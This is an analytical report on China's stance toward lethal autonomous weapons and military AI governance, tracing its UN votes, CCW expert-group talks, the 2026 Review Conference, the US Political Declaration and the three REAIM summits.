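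Zhang Junjie of the Chinese delegation explained the 2023 vote to the First Committee. He said China supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had a common understanding of questions such as how to define them. China objected to the draft because it considered the CCW the proper venue and believed new discussions in the General Assembly would harm the existing process. It also objected that the draft overlooked the word "lethal" and so confused LAWS with autonomous weapons in general.

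The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, and China abstained on ten. One of the ten affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to "autonomous weapons systems", in the wording that the UN General Assembly adopted that December. China's own papers had demanded compliance with humanitarian law, so its abstention is better explained by the missing word "lethal" than by doubt that the law applies.

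The objection about the venue had some basis in 2023, because the resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report back to the Assembly. But Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States told the committee that the CCW was the best forum and still voted in favour. South Africa dealt with its doubts by abstaining on the paragraph that requested the report and supporting the resolution as a whole, which China could also have done.

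By 2025 the objection was weaker still, because in resolution 80/57 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's draft elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". A state that wants the CCW to do the work should have little reason to oppose that. However, the Assembly also encouraged states to hold further exchanges, which China may have taken as an invitation to a second process in New York. The argument over terms also continued, because the Assembly was still discussing the challenges of "autonomous weapons systems", without "lethal".

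Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the states that explained their votes on the 2025 draft. China had set out its general view that October, in its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*. It supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to settle the characteristics of LAWS and the scope of regulation first. China asks states to "seek consensus" on these points in the English text and, more firmly, to reach agreement on them in the Chinese text. This order of work is close to the Assembly's, which also put the elements first and negotiations later.

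The dispute over the word "lethal" explains more of China's 2025 abstention than its preference for the CCW does, because the word determines which weapons a treaty would cover, and lethality is one of the five conditions in China's ban. China may also have abstained to avoid either opposing a resolution that most developing countries support or committing to the kind of treaty they want. This second motive is conjecture, but it fits the fact that China voted the same way for three years although the texts changed.

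In the October statement, China also renewed its request for restraint in developing AI weapons, which it had dropped in April. Its next paper for the CCW, *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, was less specific. Only one of the nine paragraphs deals with AI, and more of the text is about clearing landmines than about AI. China called the CCW the most appropriate forum for LAWS, asked the GGE to achieve "substantive progress as soon as possible" and stressed consensus. It did not repeat its support for a binding instrument or mention the five characteristics.

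### The rolling text and the Seventh Review Conference

The GGE on LAWS spent 2024 to 2026 on its rolling text, the draft set of elements to which the Assembly referred. The December 2025 version provisionally characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is far broader than China's unacceptable class but does not contradict it, because the group was describing the weapons under discussion rather than choosing which ones to ban, as China was.

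According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained the characterisation on the last day of the talks in September 2026. It applies to a system based on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. It still covers a system if people specify only a class of targets and the system chooses which objects in that class to attack. The radar swarm would therefore count as a LAWS, and the recallable munition most likely would too.

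The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). No delegation, including China's, blocked it. Agreeing to a working text is a modest commitment, however. On the final day, for example, Türkiye was ready to join the consensus but put on record that the elements created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

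In October 2025, China welcomed the GGE's "substantive discussions and progress". The Lieber Institute commentary, published in March 2026, reported no new Chinese working paper or change of rhetoric in the group's consultations up to then, and predicted that China would repeat familiar themes for the rest of the year.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a treaty at 98 states. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night of talks. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the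 text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue this work until 2028, and the conference left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

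Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for this outcome and does not mention China. This does not prove that China would have accepted the word "negotiate", because a delegation that prefers delay can stay quiet while others object. In October 2025 China wanted agreement on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation before any negotiation. The GGE supplied a working characterisation in September 2026, but the conference could not agree even to mention prohibitions and restrictions, so only the first condition was met. China has never said how much agreement on scope would make the conditions "mature", and the consensus rule lets it keep deciding that for itself.

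## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023, China endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague. It has not joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States unveiled at the summit on 16 February. Both documents are voluntary. China can veto a CCW text, but it could only decline to endorse these while other governments went ahead.

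### What the Political Declaration asks of its endorsers

The final text of the Political Declaration, from November 2023, contains ten measures that states "should" take. They cover every military use of AI, from payroll to weapons. States should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law
- have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences
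- train the people who use or approve the systems, so that they do not trust the machine too readily
- give each system defined uses and test it for those uses throughout its life
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

Endorsing states also promise that they "will" implement the measures, declare their commitment publicly and release "appropriate information" about what they have done.

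The Declaration bans nothing and does not mention nuclear weapons. It calls for military AI to be auditable, but Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this means auditable by a state's own defence personnel, not by outsiders. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration.

Much of the Declaration overlaps with China's 2021 position paper. The paper uses firmer language on human control ("must"), while the Declaration calls only for a responsible human chain of command. That might be satisfied if an officer is accountable for launching a weapon that nobody then supervises. The Declaration is more specific about procedure but omits China's main political requests, which concern absolute military advantage and barriers to technology.

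The declaration also clearly draws on American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and cite a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons as an example of senior-level oversight. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, presents the declaration as part of a wider American preference for non-binding statements over a treaty. China could therefore reasonably have seen it as American policy offered to other states. However, states that endorse the declaration gain some influence over its measures, because they may refine them or add new ones.

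The United States revised the text during 2023. The February version, as given in the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), opened by requiring the use of AI in armed conflict to comply with humanitarian law. The November version extended this to all military use of AI and all applicable international law. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November. In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang reported on 13 November that 45 countries had joined and noted China's absence. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among those that had joined. There were 54 endorsers by March 2024, when the State Department hosted their first plenary meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible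 Military Use of AI* (2024).

No official Chinese response appears to mention the Declaration by name. The closest is Wu Qian's answer of 30 November 2023, in the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). Wu called for consensus, referred to the papers China had given the UN and to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty. This amounts to an alternative to the Declaration, but Wu did not present it as one.

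The explanations for China's absence come from outside the government. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su 2023), a Tsinghua University report, argued that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. This criticism would apply equally to the Declaration and the REAIM process, whose first text China had endorsed.

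### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the Hague summit, attended by about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states behind the call to action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number above 60 and called the text "modest". China endorsed the call, though it recommended working through the UN.

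South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 61 states supported the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

The next day, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV noted China's attendance at the summit and asked the Foreign Ministry for details (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao said that the delegation had set out China's five principles, that these were well recognised by other parties, and that China would remain "open and constructive". The reporter did not ask about the Blueprint, and Mao did not mention it or explain China's refusal.

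At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action. Neither China nor the United States signed. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the speech by Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation. Li called on countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and supported a UN role. He also said that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces while keeping its policy transparent. This account also does not explain why China declined to sign. More states signed later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, which do not include China or the United States.

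The three texts became more specific, though not on every subject:

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | Accordance with "international legal obligations"; no mention of humanitarian law | Names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law | Names humanitarian law and human rights law |
| Human role | "Will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible; human oversight | Responsibility can never pass to machines; "appropriate human involvement", including control over force | AI advice supports human judgement; the degree of human involvement depends on context |
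| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control is "especially crucial" | No clause |
| Legal reviews | No clause | "Encourage" review procedures | "Conduct" reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
| Testing and records | Exchange lessons on reducing risk | Hold further discussions on testing and monitoring | Put testing into procurement rules; keep audit trails; report incidents |
| Access to technology | All states, especially developing ones, should benefit | Keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors"; protect civilian access | Cooperate on technology, "recognizing existing asymmetries" |
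| US Political Declaration | No mention | Acknowledged | No mention |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not sign |

The Hague text (REAIM, 2023) mostly recognised problems and invited people to study them. A government could endorse it without changing anything in its armed forces. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) a step up and considered its points on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data especially important. The Blueprint also specified that efforts under it should not hamper research and development.

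By the A Coruña summit, the list of requests had become specific enough for a defence ministry to act on. REAIM (2026) asked states for a training phase before operational use, documentation, investigations after operations and perhaps an official in charge of responsible AI. But on human control of weapons, the A Coruña text is arguably softer than the Blueprint, and none of the three texts is as categorical as China's own position, which uses the word "must". All three are also only invitations, and many of the A Coruña requests apply only "where appropriate" or "where consistent with national security".

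### The nuclear clause

Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) both linked China's refusal at the Seoul summit to nuclear weapons in their headlines. The subject was already contentious. According to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*, an American arms control official had publicly invited China and Russia that May to declare that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

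On 16 November 2024, two months after the summit, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words in its preamble. China therefore cannot have rejected the Blueprint because it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

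China may still have objected to the Blueprint's broader wording. In Seoul, states called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This could cover software that sorts radar warnings before a leader sees them, as well as the systems that carry an order to the missiles. The UN General Assembly attributes almost identical wording to France and the United Kingdom as their long-standing policy. After declining the Seoul wording, China accepted a narrower version in November that it had agreed directly with the United States.

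A vote the following year is consistent with this reading. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish doctrines confirming that control. China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, which adds that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against. The United States voted against, although the resolution quoted a US promise with approval. On this subject China was no more resistant than the other nuclear powers, and less resistant than the other four permanent members of the Security Council.

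The nuclear clause may have influenced China's decision not to sign in Seoul, but China also did not sign in A Coruña, where the text had no such clause.

### A wish for freedom to develop

Geopolitechs summarises several reasons that Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, gave for China's refusal at A Coruña. Jin wrote that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it independently. He also argued that "responsible use" is too vague, that the framework could entrench the West's lead, and that nobody can easily verify whether rivals keep their promises. The Foreign Ministry did not adopt these explanations in its own account.

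The complaint about vagueness is the weakest because the A Coruña text is the most detailed of the three, and China had endorsed the vaguest. China's own papers also do not define adequate human control or explain how to verify it.

The texts fit better with the explanation that China wanted to keep its freedom of action. Audit trails, incident reports and shared methods of legal review would expose a military's mistakes and perhaps its capabilities, and China asks for none of them in its position papers. Since 2021, it has also reserved its right to develop advanced weapons. But signing would have constrained China little, since each state decides how much to disclose and nobody checks. Britain, France, South Korea and Türkiye, which also have large arms industries, evidently found the terms acceptable.

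By 2026 China had another possible reason not to sign. If it had signed without the United States, critics could have judged the Chinese military by a standard that its main rival had not accepted. This is conjecture, but it fits China's repeated demand that major powers show restraint first.

### Who should write the rules

Chinese officials have never cited the UN's role as the reason for refusing a REAIM text, but that explanation is the closest to what they say in public. They ask for a UN role in nearly every statement on military AI. When the General Assembly was debating the subject in 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for "true multilateralism" in which every state takes part equally. The argument is a serious one because the host of a summit controls the invitations and much of the drafting, and a government that joins late receives a text largely settled by others.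 At the UN, even the smallest state can propose amendments and vote.

China evidently does not insist on working through the UN for everything. It endorsed the outcome of the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague, although REAIM was as far outside the UN then as it was in 2024. China also made its nuclear promise in a bilateral meeting, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that Chinese and U.S. leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

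In its April 2025 submission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties" while supporting the UN's role. A defender of China could therefore argue that the Hague text was acceptable because it mainly promoted discussion, while the Blueprint had begun to set standards. The Blueprint also acknowledged the American Declaration, and South Korean officials said the two had much of the same content, according to ThePrint.

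This position is coherent, but the A Coruña summit makes it harder to defend. The summit's text left out the American Declaration, cited UN resolutions on military AI and described REAIM's work as complementing parallel initiatives. The later signatories are mostly European states, but they include Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and Senegal, so the text is not simply a Western one.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the first two summits, also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. Votes there are a useful comparison because the Assembly is the forum China prefers. It adopted their first resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the catalogue record, gives the vote as 159 to 2 with 5 abstentions, but does not list how each state voted. China probably voted in favour, since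 it had told the same session that it supported stronger regulation of military AI and later submitted the views that the resolution requested.

The Assembly adopted the second resolution, 80/58 (draft L.46), by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions on 1 December 2025. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is in neither group and voted on other drafts that day, so it almost certainly voted in favour. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it now feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

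China turned down the Blueprint in Seoul but backed a resolution from the same sponsors at the UN. This seems to support China's argument about the forum, but the resolution also called for much less than the Blueprint. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks, and it arranged three days of talks. The Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution the same day, which called on nuclear states to publish doctrines. China abstained on it, although the forum was the UN.

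The extent of a text's demands on China therefore predicts China's response better than where states drafted the text. China accepted undemanding texts both inside and outside the UN, and withheld support from more demanding ones in both settings. This pattern is not proof, because there are few cases and nuclear weapons are an unusually sensitive subject. China's preference for the UN may still be sincere, since a government can care about both the forum and the demands.

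UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the talks were the first of their kind under UN auspices, and the United States did not attend. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most participants wanted to continue talking. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes the talks as a possible basis for a single permanent forum but expresses doubt that the great powers want to write common norms.

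China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, spoke on the first day. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he called military AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control "at all times". He asked for a consensus-based framework with universal participation, but the university's summary mentions no particular rule or timetable. Those conditions would be hard to meet, since the United States was absent from the meeting and Russia opposed anything binding.
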